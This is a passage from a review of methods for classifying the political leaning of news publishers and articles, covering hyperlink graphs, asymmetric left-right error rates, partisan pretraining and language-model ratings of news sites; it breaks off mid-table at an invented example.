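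Party labels can transfer well between types of text when the speakers stay the same. Yan and colleagues combined all the text from each member of the House and got an AUC of 0.99 when they trained on speeches and tested on press releases, and 0.93 when they did the reverse. But the same members appear in both sets, so the classifier may have recognised individuals by their districts or favourite causes, much as a news classifier recognises publishers. Results can be far worse with different speakers. In *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022), a classifier trained to identify the parties of ordinary Polish Twitter users had an F1 of 0.35 on posts by politicians.

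Classifiers seem to lose some accuracy whenever the type of text changes, even when the labels have nothing to do with left and right. *Classifying multilingual party manifestos* (2023) describes an experiment in which Osnabrügge and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the topics of manifesto statements. It was correct 64.1% of the time on other manifesto statements and 50.7% of the time on speeches from the New Zealand parliament.

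## What do links between news sites reveal, and when do they mislead?

Online news articles often link to other websites, and researchers use these links to estimate political leaning in two ways. They can give a classifier an article's links along with its text. They can also draw a graph with a point for each publisher and a line for each link, then estimate a publisher's leaning from the publishers connected to it. Both methods assume that publishers mostly link to others with similar politics.

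### Links inside an article

Kulkarni, Skiena and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-view Models for Political Ideology Detection of News Articles*, took 120,000 articles from 59 American publishers and gave each article its publisher's AllSides rating. They then used a graph of links to give every publisher a vector, so that publishers with similar neighbours have similar vectors. If an article contains *n* links, and *F*(*l*) is the vector of the publisher that link *l* leads to, the article's link vector is the average

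*z* = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*l*)

| What the classifier used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 34.53 |
| Links | 55.10 |
| Title | 59.24 |
| Text | 68.92 |
| Title and text | 69.54 |
| Title, text and links | 79.67 |

Adding the title to the text raised the classifier's score by less than a point, but adding the links raised it by ten more. The links must therefore contain information that the classifier could not get from the words.

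The information in the links may be the publisher's identity. Kulkarni and colleagues split the articles at random and report no test on new publishers. They removed publishers' links to themselves and links that a publisher repeats across its articles, such as those to its social media pages. But a publisher that often cites the same few sources would still be easy to recognise.

A link doesn't necessarily show political agreement. In one example, a *New York Times* article about Scott Pruitt's finances links to The Intercept, which had reported part of the story first. The *Times* would owe a right-wing publisher the same credit for reporting it first.

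### How ratings spread through a graph

Label spreading is a simple way to estimate leanings from a graph. Researchers fix the scores of rated publishers at −1 for left and +1 for right and start all the others at 0. They then replace each unrated publisher's score with the average of its neighbours' scores, weighted by the number of links, and repeat this until the scores settle.

Take an invented graph of five publishers. L has a left rating, R has a right rating, and X, Y and Z have none. There are 8 links between L and X, 2 between X and Y, 2 between Y and Z, and 8 between Z and R. The scores must satisfy

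X = (8 × (−1) + 2Y) / 10

Y = (2X + 2Z) / 4

Z = (2Y + 8 × 1) / 10

The solution is X = −0.8, Y = 0 and Z = +0.8, which looks reasonable.

Now suppose that Z publishes a series of attacks on L, with ten links to the articles it is attacking. A program that only counts links treats these as ten more signs of similarity, so the last equation becomes

Z = (2Y + 8 − 10) / 20

In the first round, Z's score is −0.1 instead of +0.8. That pulls Y left, and Y then pulls X and Z further left. If the ten links were marked as hostile, the program could count them as evidence for the opposite leaning, adding 10 instead of subtracting it.

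| Publisher | Without the attacks | Attacks counted as ordinary links | Attacks counted in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.80 | −0.91 | −0.79 |
| Y | 0.00 | −0.53 | +0.06 |
| Z | +0.80 | −0.15 | +0.91 |

Counting the attacks as ordinary links puts a right-wing publisher slightly on the left. It also moves Y from the centre to the left, although none of Y's own links change.

The example does not account for who made each link. If a publisher's score depended only on the links it receives, Z could attack L without directly changing its own score.

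### Incoming and outgoing links

*Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues, 2024) estimates how reliable publishers are from a graph of the links between them. The graph is based on 103 million articles, collected in August of each year from 2019 to 2022, and has 17,057 English-language publishers and 909,354 connections. Each connection has a direction and a weight *w*(*s*, *t*), the share of publisher *s*'s links that lead to publisher *t*.

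Sánchez-Cortés, Burdisso and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Media Landscape*, used the same graph to predict political leaning. They set *r* to −1 for publishers with a left rating, +1 for those with a right rating and 0 for the rest, then tried four ways of calculating a score *ρ*:

- The outgoing strategy uses the publishers that *s* links to: *ρ*(*s*) = Σ *w*(*s*, *t*) [*r*(*t*) + *γρ*(*t*)]. The number *γ* controls how far influence travels through the graph. They chose 0.15, so close neighbours matter most.
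- The incoming strategy uses the publishers that link to *s*: *ρ*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + *γ* Σ *w*(*t*, *s*) *ρ*(*t*).
- The combined strategy adds the negative scores from outgoing links to the positive scores from incoming links.
- In the investment strategy, each publisher divides its score among the publishers it links to, then collects a share of everything they received. It therefore picks up the leaning of other publishers that link to the same places.

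They tested these on publishers with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, hiding a fifth of the ratings at a time and predicting those from the rest. They also used data from CheckThat!, a 2023 contest that used AllSides ratings.

| Strategy | Macro-F1, left or right | F1 in the contest, left, centre or right |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 60.42 | 63.2 |
| Incoming | 74.08 | 76.0 |
| Combined | 64.90 | 67.0 |
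| Investment | 77.77 | 78.4 |

The investment strategy was 79.85% accurate on the two-class task, compared with 65.40% for always answering "left". House style can't explain the difference, because the method doesn't use the text.

Incoming links were much more informative than outgoing ones, and Burdisso and colleagues found the same for reliability. This may be because publishers of every leaning link to the same famous newspapers, so an outgoing link to one of them reveals little.

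The combined strategy makes more sense for reliability than for politics. It assumes that a publisher loses reliability by linking to bad sources and gains it when good sources link to it. For politics, with left as −1 and right as +1, this means that only outgoing links can move a publisher left and only incoming links can move it right, and there is no obvious reason for that difference.

The investment strategy's F1 of 78.4 is higher than the 72.7 of the best contest entry, but the two scores probably come from different sets of publishers. The official test set has 102 publishers, and no number of correct classifications out of 102 gives the strategy's reported accuracy of 78.6%. The accuracies of all four strategies fit a test set of 42 publishers, which is 41% of the official one. Burdisso and colleagues report that only about 40% of the publishers with reliability ratings appear in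 their graph, so Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues most likely tested only the publishers in that graph.

If so, the investment strategy was right about 33 of 42 publishers and gave no answer for the other 60, while the best contest entry was right about 74 of 102. With only 42 publishers, the margin of error on the strategy's accuracy is about 12 percentage points. Its mean absolute error of 0.214 equals 9 divided by 42, so each of its nine mistakes was between neighbouring classes and it never confused left with right.

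### Links, audiences and text compared

*A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) compares several kinds of evidence about the same publishers. Its new dataset has 2,550 publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check rates on a five-point scale, and it also uses an older set of 475 with three classes. The evidence comes from five sources, which the paper calls views:

- a graph of hyperlinks, with 528,214 websites in the version for the new dataset
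- a graph of websites with overlapping audiences, from the traffic service Alexa
- a graph made by asking GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for five websites similar to each publisher
- the publisher's articles
- its Wikipedia entry

The table gives the macro-F1 for leaning. Where the paper tried several versions of a graph, the table shows the best one.

| Evidence | 475 publishers, three classes | 2,550 publishers, five classes |
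|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 17.91 | 9.21 |
| GPT-3.5 graph | 35.14 | 26.77 |
| Hyperlink graph | 41.49 | 31.15 |
| Audience graph | 60.54 | 40.44 |
| Articles | 76.16 | 71.74 |
| Articles and Wikipedia | 81.47 | 72.41 |

Text is clearly the best single kind of evidence here, and audiences seem to reveal more than links. On the larger dataset, though, the two graphs don't cover the same publishers. Judging by the reported accuracies, the hyperlink graph appears to have been scored on 231 of the 254 test publishers, and the audience graph on at most 204 and possibly only 102. Publishers with known audiences may be easier to classify, so the comparison may favor the audience graph.

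The hyperlink graph was also at a disadvantage because it stored every link in both directions, so a program couldn't tell incoming links from outgoing ones. That distinction mattered a great deal to Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues. It also lacked the facts about each website that the audience graph included, such as traffic rank, and had only placeholder values instead.

On the larger dataset, a standard classifier scored 69.09 with articles and Wikipedia and 69.29 when it also had the hyperlink graph. Kulkarni and colleagues gained ten points from links in 2018, but they tested on articles from familiar publishers, while *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* tests on new ones. The difference in gains hints that the links in the 2018 study may have mainly helped the classifier to recognise publishers, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

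On the smaller dataset, articles and the audience graph together scored 91.56. Adding hyperlinks and Wikipedia raised the score to 95.53, but then adding the GPT-3.5 graph lowered it to 93.46. The corresponding accuracies for the last two scores are consistent with 43 and 42 correct answers out of 45, so the apparent harm from the GPT-3.5 graph is a difference of one publisher. The paper concludes that two or three views are usually enough.

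The paper's highest scores, 97.60 on the smaller dataset and 78.00 on the larger, come from a program that learns how much weight to give each of the five views for each publisher. For the smaller dataset, the paper reports an accuracy of 97.6% and a mean absolute error of 0.098, which can't both be right for the same predictions. With three classes, a prediction can be off by at most 2, so mistakes on 2.4% of publishers would give a mean absolute error of at most 0.048.

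On the larger dataset, the program makes fewer mistakes than the standard classifier that uses articles, Wikipedia and hyperlinks, but its mistakes are larger. They average about 2.5 steps on the five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the classifier.

The strong results with audience data will also be hard to repeat for new publishers because, as Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues note, Alexa's traffic data is no longer available.

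### Does like link to like?

On average, news sites are linked to sites with similar political leanings. In *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption*, Garimella, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied 1,295 news publishers, using ratings based on the politics of the Twitter users who shared their pages. A publisher's leaning had a correlation of 0.696 with the average leaning of the publishers connected to it by hyperlinks. The correlation was 0.777 when publishers were connected by shared visitors instead.

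The average publisher in the hyperlink graph had 498 neighbours, more than a third of the other publishers, so a single link between two publishers is weak evidence. The correlation could also be high if every publisher's neighbours leaned left, as long as the neighbours of right-wing publishers leaned left less strongly.

Lin, Bagrow and Lazer (2011), in *More Voices Than Ever*, found something like this in coverage of the US Congress around the 2010 elections. They counted the links from blogs to news sites and to other blogs:

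| Links from | To Democratic-slanted news | To Republican-slanted news | To Democratic-slanted blogs | To Republican-slanted blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic-slanted blogs | 895 | 298 | 623 | 299 |
| Republican-slanted blogs | 500 | 256 | 293 | 287 |

Republican-slanted blogs made 59% of their links to Democratic-slanted sites, compared with 72% for Democratic-slanted blogs. A program that rated each blog by the average slant of the sites it links to would therefore put both groups on the left. It could still tell them apart if it compared each blog's score with the typical blog's instead of with zero, the neutral point.

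In this study, however, "slant" means mentioning one party's legislators more often than their share of Congress would predict, whether or not the coverage favours them. MSNBC counts as Republican-slanted, and so would a liberal blog that attacked Republicans every day. Some of the 500 links could therefore be from liberal blogs to liberal news sites.

By contrast, Pak and colleagues found that liberal publishers linked to liberal and neutral ones, while conservative publishers linked more exclusively to conservative ones. Their study covered 89 publishers and is summarised in *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers* (Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues, 2021).

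Some people link to a news site to criticise it. In *Characterizing Online Criticism of Partisan News Media Using Weakly Supervised Learning*, Shivaram, Bilgic and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find tweets that criticise the publisher they mention or link to. It flagged about 45,000 of 1.2 million tweets, or 4%. The share was about 9% for CNN and 7% for Fox News. Excluding these tweets made people's news diets look slightly less diverse, lowering the average diversity score from 0.358 to 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1.

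Part of that fall may come from the method. One of the rules for labelling the training data assumes that someone who engages almost entirely with one side is criticising the other whenever they mention it. Tweets may also be a poor guide to news articles, which often link to a rival just to credit its reporting.

### Missing links and planted links

Small and new publishers are the hardest to place in a graph. Burdisso and colleagues note that other publishers may take a while to link to a new one. They suggest giving a publisher outside the graph a score of 0, meaning "unknown". But in the two-class test, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues label every score of 0 or below as left, so a publisher within the graph that gets no information from its links counts as left.

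That guess is often right, because their ratings include nearly twice as many left-leaning publishers as right-leaning ones. It may have contributed to the investment strategy's higher F1 on the left, 84.56 against 70.97 on the right. The paper's text swaps these two scores, but the left score is higher in its results table, which is consistent with the larger number of left-leaning publishers.

Owners can also link their own sites to one another. Sehgal and colleagues found eight health and science sites that were almost completely interlinked and belonged to a network of 102 sites with one owner. They also found three political sites that all linked to one another and had a single owner, although they were registered to three different companies.

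If a group of unrated sites, even a hundred of them, has only one link to the rest of a graph, label spreading gives them all the score of the publisher at the other end. Shared ownership also makes a test easier if one of an owner's sites has a known rating and another is in the test set. The owner may well give all its sites the same politics, but such a test would show little about how the method works on independent publishers.

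Anyone who knows how such a system works could try to manipulate it, and outgoing links are the easiest to fake. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) found that sites promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory linked to 148 of 167 authentic news sites, but only 36 of the 167 linked back. A partisan site could similarly link to Reuters every day to look more neutral.

Incoming links are harder to get, but someone with many sites can create them. The incoming strategy weights each link by its share of the linking publisher's total links, so a small right-rated site that links to only one publisher could influence that publisher's score far more than Fox News could with one link among thousands.

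The ratings could also make links look more informative than they are. Reviewers at AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check read articles and may notice whom a publisher cites. If that affects their ratings, links predict the ratings partly because the reviewers were influenced by them. The correlation that Garimella and colleagues found avoids this problem because their ratings come from audiences. To check whether citations influence the expert ratings, researchers could ask reviewers to judge articles with the links and the names of cited publishers removed.

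### How to measure dependence on links

Researchers can measure how much a classifier depends on links by changing the links and leaving everything else alone:

1. They can remove some links, such as all those between sites with the same owner, and recalculate the scores.
2. They can rewire the graph by repeatedly picking two links, A to B and C to D, and replacing them with A to D and C to B. Every publisher keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links, but its partners become random. If the classifier does just as well afterwards, it was relying on how many links a publisher has, not on whom it links to.
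3. They can mask the links in test articles, without retraining the classifier, and measure the flip rate.

Kulkarni and colleagues made a comparison similar to masking, but they trained separate classifiers with and without links. The ten-point gap therefore measures how much the links add, not how much the finished classifier depends on them. Masking the links in that classifier could lower its score well below 69.54, the score of the classifier trained without links.

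Burdisso and colleagues also tried smaller graphs, each built from one month of articles and containing 171,810 to 354,386 connections. Their two best strategies for reliability did best on the full graph, and the incoming strategy was more sensitive to the choice of month. But the smaller graphs also have fewer publishers and cover a shorter period, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the links.

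Neither Kulkarni and colleagues nor Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues report a test with rewired or masked links. Rewiring would be fairly easy to try, since Burdisso and colleagues have released their data and the code that builds the graph.

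## Does the classifier make different mistakes about the left and the right?

A classifier could ignore every shortcut and still treat one side worse, for example by calling conservative articles liberal more often than the reverse. Accuracy would not reveal this, because it counts every mistake the same. Researchers need separate error rates for each side:

- The reversal rate for left articles is the share of them that the classifier labels right. For right articles, it is the share labelled left.
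- The missed-bias rate is the share of biased articles or sentences that the classifier labels neutral.
- The false-attribution rate is the share of neutral articles or sentences that it labels biased.

Suppose two classifiers each label 100 left, 100 centre and 100 right articles (the figures are invented, and centre counts as neutral):

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Left articles labelled left | 80% | 60% |
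| Left articles labelled centre (missed bias) | 15% | 10% |
| Left articles labelled right (reversal) | 5% | 30% |
| Right articles labelled right | 60% | 80% |
| Right articles labelled centre (missed bias) | 10% | 15% |
| Right articles labelled left (reversal) | 30% | 5% |
| Centre articles labelled left (false attribution) | 25% | 5% |
| Centre articles labelled right (false attribution) | 5% | 25% |
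| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The two classifiers make the same errors with left and right swapped, so their macro-F1 and mean absolute error are also identical. But a researcher who used classifier A to describe this balanced collection would count 135 left articles and 70 right ones, and one who used classifier B would count the reverse.

A low missed-bias rate means little unless the false-attribution rate is also known. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) describes a classifier that found 64 of 66 right-leaning articles but was also highly sensitive to political keywords and sometimes labelled factual reporting as biased.

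Classifiers with similar overall scores can make very different political errors. Chatterjee and Bauer tested several versions of RoBERTa on AllSides articles from unseen publishers, and two of them had macro-F1 scores of 34.4 and 34.1. The first labelled 48% of left articles as right and 28% of right articles as left. For the second, which had extra training, the figures were 23% and 34%.

The second version made fewer reversals overall, but it was no better at identifying an article's political leaning. It classified 39% of the left and right articles correctly, compared with 42% for the first version, and labelled 35% of them "centre", up from 15%. Its reversal rate for left articles also had a standard deviation of 17 points across training runs, so another run could easily have shown the opposite imbalance between left and right.

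### Missed bias in matched stories

Chatterjee and Bauer broke down the classifier's errors by publisher in BASIL, the *In Plain Sight* dataset of matched reports from Fox News, HuffPost and the *New York Times*. Annotators compared the three reports on each event without knowing who had published them, and marked two kinds of bias. Lexical bias is in the wording, as when Fox described "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions". Informational bias is in the choice of facts, as when a Fox report on Democrats demanding the release of an official investigation added that they were collecting supporters' email addresses.

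The versions of RoBERTa were trained further on about 339,000 news articles. They learned to fill in hidden words, and a triplet loss moved articles with the same leaning closer together and articles with opposite leanings further apart. Some versions also learned to predict an article's themes, its tone or both, using labels from GDELT, a database that codes news automatically. The theme labels are 2,000 codes for what an article discusses, the tone label is a single number for how positive or negative it is, and neither gives the article's politics.

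Chatterjee and Bauer then trained each version to recognise biased sentences in BASIL and tested it in ten rounds, with 400 test sentences in each. These are the missed-bias rates for lexical bias:

| Version | Fox News | HuffPost | *New York Times* | Fox minus *Times* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 57.2% | 43.8% | 39.2% | +18.0 points |
| Extra training | 51.6% | 52.4% | 52.7% | −1.1 |
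| Extra training with themes | 51.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | +7.4 |
| Extra training with tone | 51.2% | 39.6% | 42.7% | +8.5 |
| Extra training with both | 45.4% | 37.1% | 36.9% | +8.5 |

Adding themes and tone to the extra training reduced missed bias at both Fox and the *Times*, but the improvement was larger at the *Times*. Before the change, the classifier missed more bias at the *Times*, by 1.1 points. Afterwards it missed more at Fox, by 8.5 points. A classifier can therefore become less even-handed even when it misses less bias at both outlets.

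Whether that happened here depends on which model is the baseline. The version with both kinds of supervision has a gap of 8.5 points, compared with 18.0 for plain RoBERTa. The gap almost disappeared after extra training without themes or tone, but mainly because that version missed far more of the bias in the *Times*.

With the added supervision, the classifier found more bias, but its overall false-attribution rate for lexical bias also rose from 12.2% to 15.4%. The reported rates are consistent with about 22 sentences containing lexical bias in each test round, or 220 in all. If so, the classifier detected 27 more biased sentences and wrongly flagged about 120 more neutral ones.

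False alarms matter most when someone uses the classifier to compare publishers. Write *p* for the true share of biased sentences, *m* for the missed-bias rate and *a* for the false-attribution rate. The share of sentences that the classifier flags is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

About 5.5% of sentences in BASIL have lexical bias. If that were the true share at both publishers, the version with both kinds of supervision would flag 17.7% of sentences at Fox and 18.5% at the *Times*, more than three times the true share. The 8.5-point gap in missed bias would account for only half a percentage point of the difference between the publishers, while an equal gap in false attributions would shift the comparison by eight points.

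### How certain is the gap?

With 22 biased sentences per round, each publisher has only about seven, so a single sentence can change its missed-bias rate for that round by 14 points. If we treat the ten rounds as independent, the 8.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points, so there may be no real gap. The 15.8-point fall at the *Times* is larger than its margin of error of about 13 points. But it is also the biggest improvement among 36 comparisons (two kinds of bias, two error rates, three publishers and three forms of supervision), so it is probably partly due to luck.

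Chatterjee and Bauer also ran a second set of experiments, using about a million articles for the extra training. Plain RoBERTa gets no extra training, so its results should have stayed the same, but its missed-bias rate at the *Times* rose from 39.2% to 48.4%. That nine-point difference, with the method unchanged, is as large as the gap in question.

In that second set, the gap between Fox and the *Times* was 12.9 points without themes and tone, 19.9 with both, and 15.6 for plain RoBERTa. The near-zero gap in the first set therefore looks like the exception, and these classifiers probably miss more loaded language from Fox than from the *Times*, at least in this small collection of sentences.

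However, plain RoBERTa missed more informational bias at the *Times* (45.5%) than at Fox (34.7%), and so did the version with both kinds of supervision. Informational bias makes up 72% of the bias that BASIL's annotators marked.

The overall benefits of themes and tone are uncertain too. Using both raised the F1 for lexical bias by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +7.9. No gain on BASIL or on two collections of tweets was clearly above zero, and the only clear change was a loss of 3.5 points on informational bias. Themes alone produced a small gain on the AllSides articles, but Chatterjee and Bauer had used that test set to choose their training settings.

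### What does partisan training text do?

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether a language model acquires a political leaning before anyone trains it as a classifier. They gave RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, extra training on six collections of text, one from news and one from Reddit for each of left, centre and right. They filtered out text that looked hateful, to see whether partisan writing was enough to cause unfairness without it.

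The Political Compass, a questionnaire with 62 statements, was used to score the models' politics on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to +10. Training on left-wing Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, six points in the liberal direction. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. More partisan text and longer training did not push the model to the extremes.

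Feng and colleagues then trained plain RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. The models differed only in the partisan text they had been trained on. On one of the two hate-speech datasets, the partisan versions' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%. On misinformation it ranged from 86.0% to 88.6%, and both right-trained versions scored lower than both left-trained ones.

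The scores for particular groups and publishers varied more. This table averages the two left-trained versions and the two right-trained ones:

| Test material | Left-trained | Right-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech against Black people | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| Hate speech against LGBTQ+ people | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| Hate speech against white people | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| Hate speech against men | 85.9 | 85.3 |
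| Misinformation, five left-leaning publishers | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Misinformation, five right-leaning publishers | 91.0 | 89.3 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that models trained on left-wing text are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, while those trained on right-wing text are better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. They also conclude that each is stricter about misinformation from the other side. The averages mostly support these conclusions, except for hate speech against men, which the model trained on right-wing news detected best and the one trained on right-wing Reddit posts detected worst.

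The evidence about publishers is weak. The scores are consistent with test sets of only 27 articles from *National Review* and 28 from the *Washington Examiner*. All five right-leaning publishers together seem to have had 222 articles, of which the left-trained models classified an average of 201 correctly and the right-trained models 198. Accuracy alone also can't show that a model is strict with a publisher, because a strict model would catch more of the publisher's false stories but also wrongly flag more of its true ones.

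Later studies support the idea that a political tilt can change a model's judgments without much effect on its overall accuracy. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told language models to adopt political personas. Accuracy changed little, but the models tended to defend their assigned side and play down harm to the other.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used the same source of hate-speech examples as Feng and colleagues and found that such effects were real but modest. Personas could move one model's economic score by almost ten points on the Political Compass. Yet across eight models, the estimated probability of hate speech, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied with personas and their political leanings by a standard deviation of at most 0.13. The targeted group made a clearer difference. The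 models separated hateful from harmless examples much better for LGBTQ+ people than for women, with average AUCs of 0.69 and 0.57. Both studies gave models instructions instead of training them on partisan text, so neither directly repeats the 2023 experiment.

Debevc and colleagues also show that a model's position on the Political Compass depends heavily on the wording and language of the questions and the format of the answers. Their smallest model scored near the centre because its answers had no consistent direction, not because it was moderate. This makes the six-point shift in RoBERTa hard to interpret, but it does not undermine the comparison of the classifiers, because Feng and colleagues chose the partisan text by its source, not by the questionnaire.

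Ordinary training data may produce a tilt without anyone intending it. The imbalance between left-leaning and right-leaning publishers in RefinedWeb also appears in two other collections of training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* matched documents in these collections to partisan publishers, and left-leaning publishers supplied 85% of the matched documents in one and 80% in the other. Left-leaning publishers also made up 79% of the study's list of publishers, so these figures partly reflect which publishers the list includes.

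*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reports a related imbalance in ten language models. Texts by far-right and nationalist parties were harder for the models to predict than texts by social-democratic ones. The pattern was much the same before and after the models were trained to follow instructions, which suggests that it comes from their earlier training on large amounts of text. Texts that are harder to predict aren't necessarily misclassified more often, and only a test of a classifier's errors can show whether the two are linked.

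### Is the fault in the classifier, the labels or the news?

*Yesterday's News* reports such a test for classifiers that separate reliable from unreliable publishers, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as labels. These are the estimated shares of articles that the classifier labelled correctly:

| Publisher's rating | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Questionable | 46% | 46% | 31% |

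The classifier wrongly flagged 21% of articles from reliable right-leaning publishers, compared with 14% for reliable left-leaning ones. It also missed articles from questionable publishers more often when the publisher leaned right. It is therefore worse at telling reliable right-leaning publishers from questionable ones, rather than simply harsher on them all. These estimates allow for several other differences, including how many training articles each publisher had.

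The paper concludes that the classifier discriminates against publishers of one political group, but inaccurate labels may explain part of the difference. When the researchers read 157 articles from a range of publishers, they judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible. Many articles that "escaped" may therefore have been sound pieces from publishers with bad ratings. Another possible explanation is that reliable right-leaning publishers write more like unreliable ones than reliable left-leaning publishers do, which would make them harder for any text-based classifier to classify correctly.

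Contested labels can make a fair classifier look unfair. Suppose that 100 sentences are unfair to the left and 100 are unfair to the right, and that left-leaning annotators mark 90 of the first group as biased but only 60 of the second. Measured against their labels, a classifier that copies the annotators perfectly makes no errors, although it misses 10 sentences that are unfair to the left and 40 that are unfair to the right. A classifier that correctly identifies all 200 is counted as making 10 false positives in the first group and 40 in the second, so it appears to exaggerate bias against the right.

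BASIL's labels are open to this kind of dispute. Two annotators marked the same articles separately, and comparing their lexical-bias markings gave an F1 of only 0.14 out of 1. They settled on the final labels by discussion, which can correct one annotator's prejudice but not one they share.

Disagreement about labels explains only some errors. *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) attributes 24.5% of a language model's mistakes in coding political bias to ambiguous cases, such as articles that could be either taking a side or merely covering a topic, and 73.4% to missed cues, including rhetorical devices and framing.

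Comparing reports on the same event at least rules out differences in topic as a cause of unequal errors. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) similarly argues that although any one of its language-model labels may carry the model's bias, the difference between the labels of two articles about the same event is still informative. This holds if the model shifts every label equally far to the left, because the shift cancels out, but not if it makes larger errors on one side.

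To separate the three causes, researchers could hide the publishers' names and have equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing annotators label matched stories independently. They would then calculate the classifier's error rates for each publisher twice, once against each group's labels. They would also score individual annotators against the others in the same way, to see whether people find one publisher's bias harder to spot.

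| Result | Likeliest cause of the gap |
|---|---|
| The gap appears with one group's labels but disappears or reverses with the other's | The labels |
| The gap appears with both groups' labels, and individual annotators have it too | Real differences between the publishers' articles |
| The gap appears with both groups' labels, but individual annotators do not have it | The classifier |

Researchers could check the last result by swapping only the parties or politicians named in a loaded sentence. If the classifier flags an insult aimed at a Democrat but misses the same insult aimed at a Republican, the difference can't come from the publisher's style. People would still need to confirm that the new sentence makes sense, since some phrases are insulting only to one side.

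Part of this comparison is already possible with BASIL. *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024) notes that the dataset includes five annotators' separate annotations, and *In Plain Sight* says that the annotators recorded their feelings about the main political figures before reading. But BASIL has only about 450 sentences with lexical bias, so it could reliably reveal only a large gap.

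## Do large language models avoid these problems?

A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 can classify news without training on labelled articles. The user defines left, centre and right in a prompt, adds an article and asks for one of the three labels. The model calculates a probability for each word that could come next and normally answers with the most likely label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, or few-shot classification if the prompt also includes some labelled examples.

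Prompted models are not trained on the labels used for BERT and similar models. Those labels mostly matched the publisher's rating, so training rewarded a model for identifying an article's publisher. But a prompted model can still link a publisher's name to a political leaning, because its pre-training text includes passages that describe Breitbart as far-right or the *New York Times* as liberal.

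### What does a model learn about publishers in pre-training?

The simplest test is to give the model only a web address. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, did this with gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 that had no internet access. They asked it to rate 5,877 websites on a seven-point scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), or to return a code if it could not classify a site. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, and the two placed only one site at opposite extremes.

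The paper gives a sample size of 5,877 for the correlation of 0.89, but GPT-4 rated only 1,975 of those sites (34%), so the correlation must describe only the rated ones. These were mostly the easier sites to rate. Each extra point on a popularity scale from 0 to 10 cut the odds of getting no rating by about 70%. Among equally popular sites, those in the three middle categories had about 25 times the odds of getting no rating as those on the right or far right, and about nine times the odds of those on the left or far left. Sites are easier to put in the correct order when most of them are clearly partisan.

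GPT-4 was also better at telling which side a site was on than how far it leaned. Among the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates left or far left, the correlation was only 0.12. Some of that drop is inevitable, because sites within one group differ less from one another.

A site's popularity also affected the ratings. The correlation was 0.64 for the least popular quarter of sites, peaked at 0.91 for the second most popular quarter, and fell to 0.77 for the most popular. Hernandes and Corsi suggest that GPT-4 had seen too little text about obscure sites and too many conflicting opinions about famous ones. For instance, it rated *The Economist* centre-right, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it centre and AllSides slightly to the left.

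GPT-4 did not need to read any articles to get these results. It may have learned some of the ratings directly, since Media Bias/Fact Check publishes them online. Some web addresses also contain a political word, which may have helped.

In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer tried the same approach with credibility. A GPT model rated more than 7,000 websites, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, according to Hernandes and Corsi. That is moderate, but correlations between human rating services themselves range from 0.32 to 0.90.

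*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of news sites based on the web address alone with their ratings based on the homepage text. The models labelled each site reliable or unreliable, and the researchers checked the labels against those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 with the address alone and 0.85 with the homepage text. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79.

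The homepage therefore added only two to seven points. This gain doesn't show how much evidence the text contains, because a homepage usually shows the publisher's name as well. To measure the text's own contribution, researchers would also need to test homepages with the name and other identifying details removed. If the F1 stayed near 0.80, the text alone would be enough, whereas a fall to 0.60 would mean that the models depend heavily on the name.

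A model's own explanations can't settle this. Loru and colleagues asked each model to list the words on the homepage that had determined its rating. For unreliable sites these included "trump" and "deep state", and for reliable ones GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B often gave "local news". Two of the models could rate sites almost as well without the homepage, so the words they listed, though plausible as reasons, may not have determined their ratings.

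### Hiding, showing and swapping the publisher's name

Researchers can measure how much a publisher's name affects a model's answer by keeping the article's text fixed and changing only the name in the prompt. They can leave the name out, show the real one, or replace it with the name of a publisher with the opposite political leaning. If the model's answer depends only on the text, it will be the same in all three cases.

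Here is an invented example, in which the figures are the share of articles that a model labels "right":

| Where the articles come from | No name | Left-leaning name | Right-leaning name |
|---|---|---|---|
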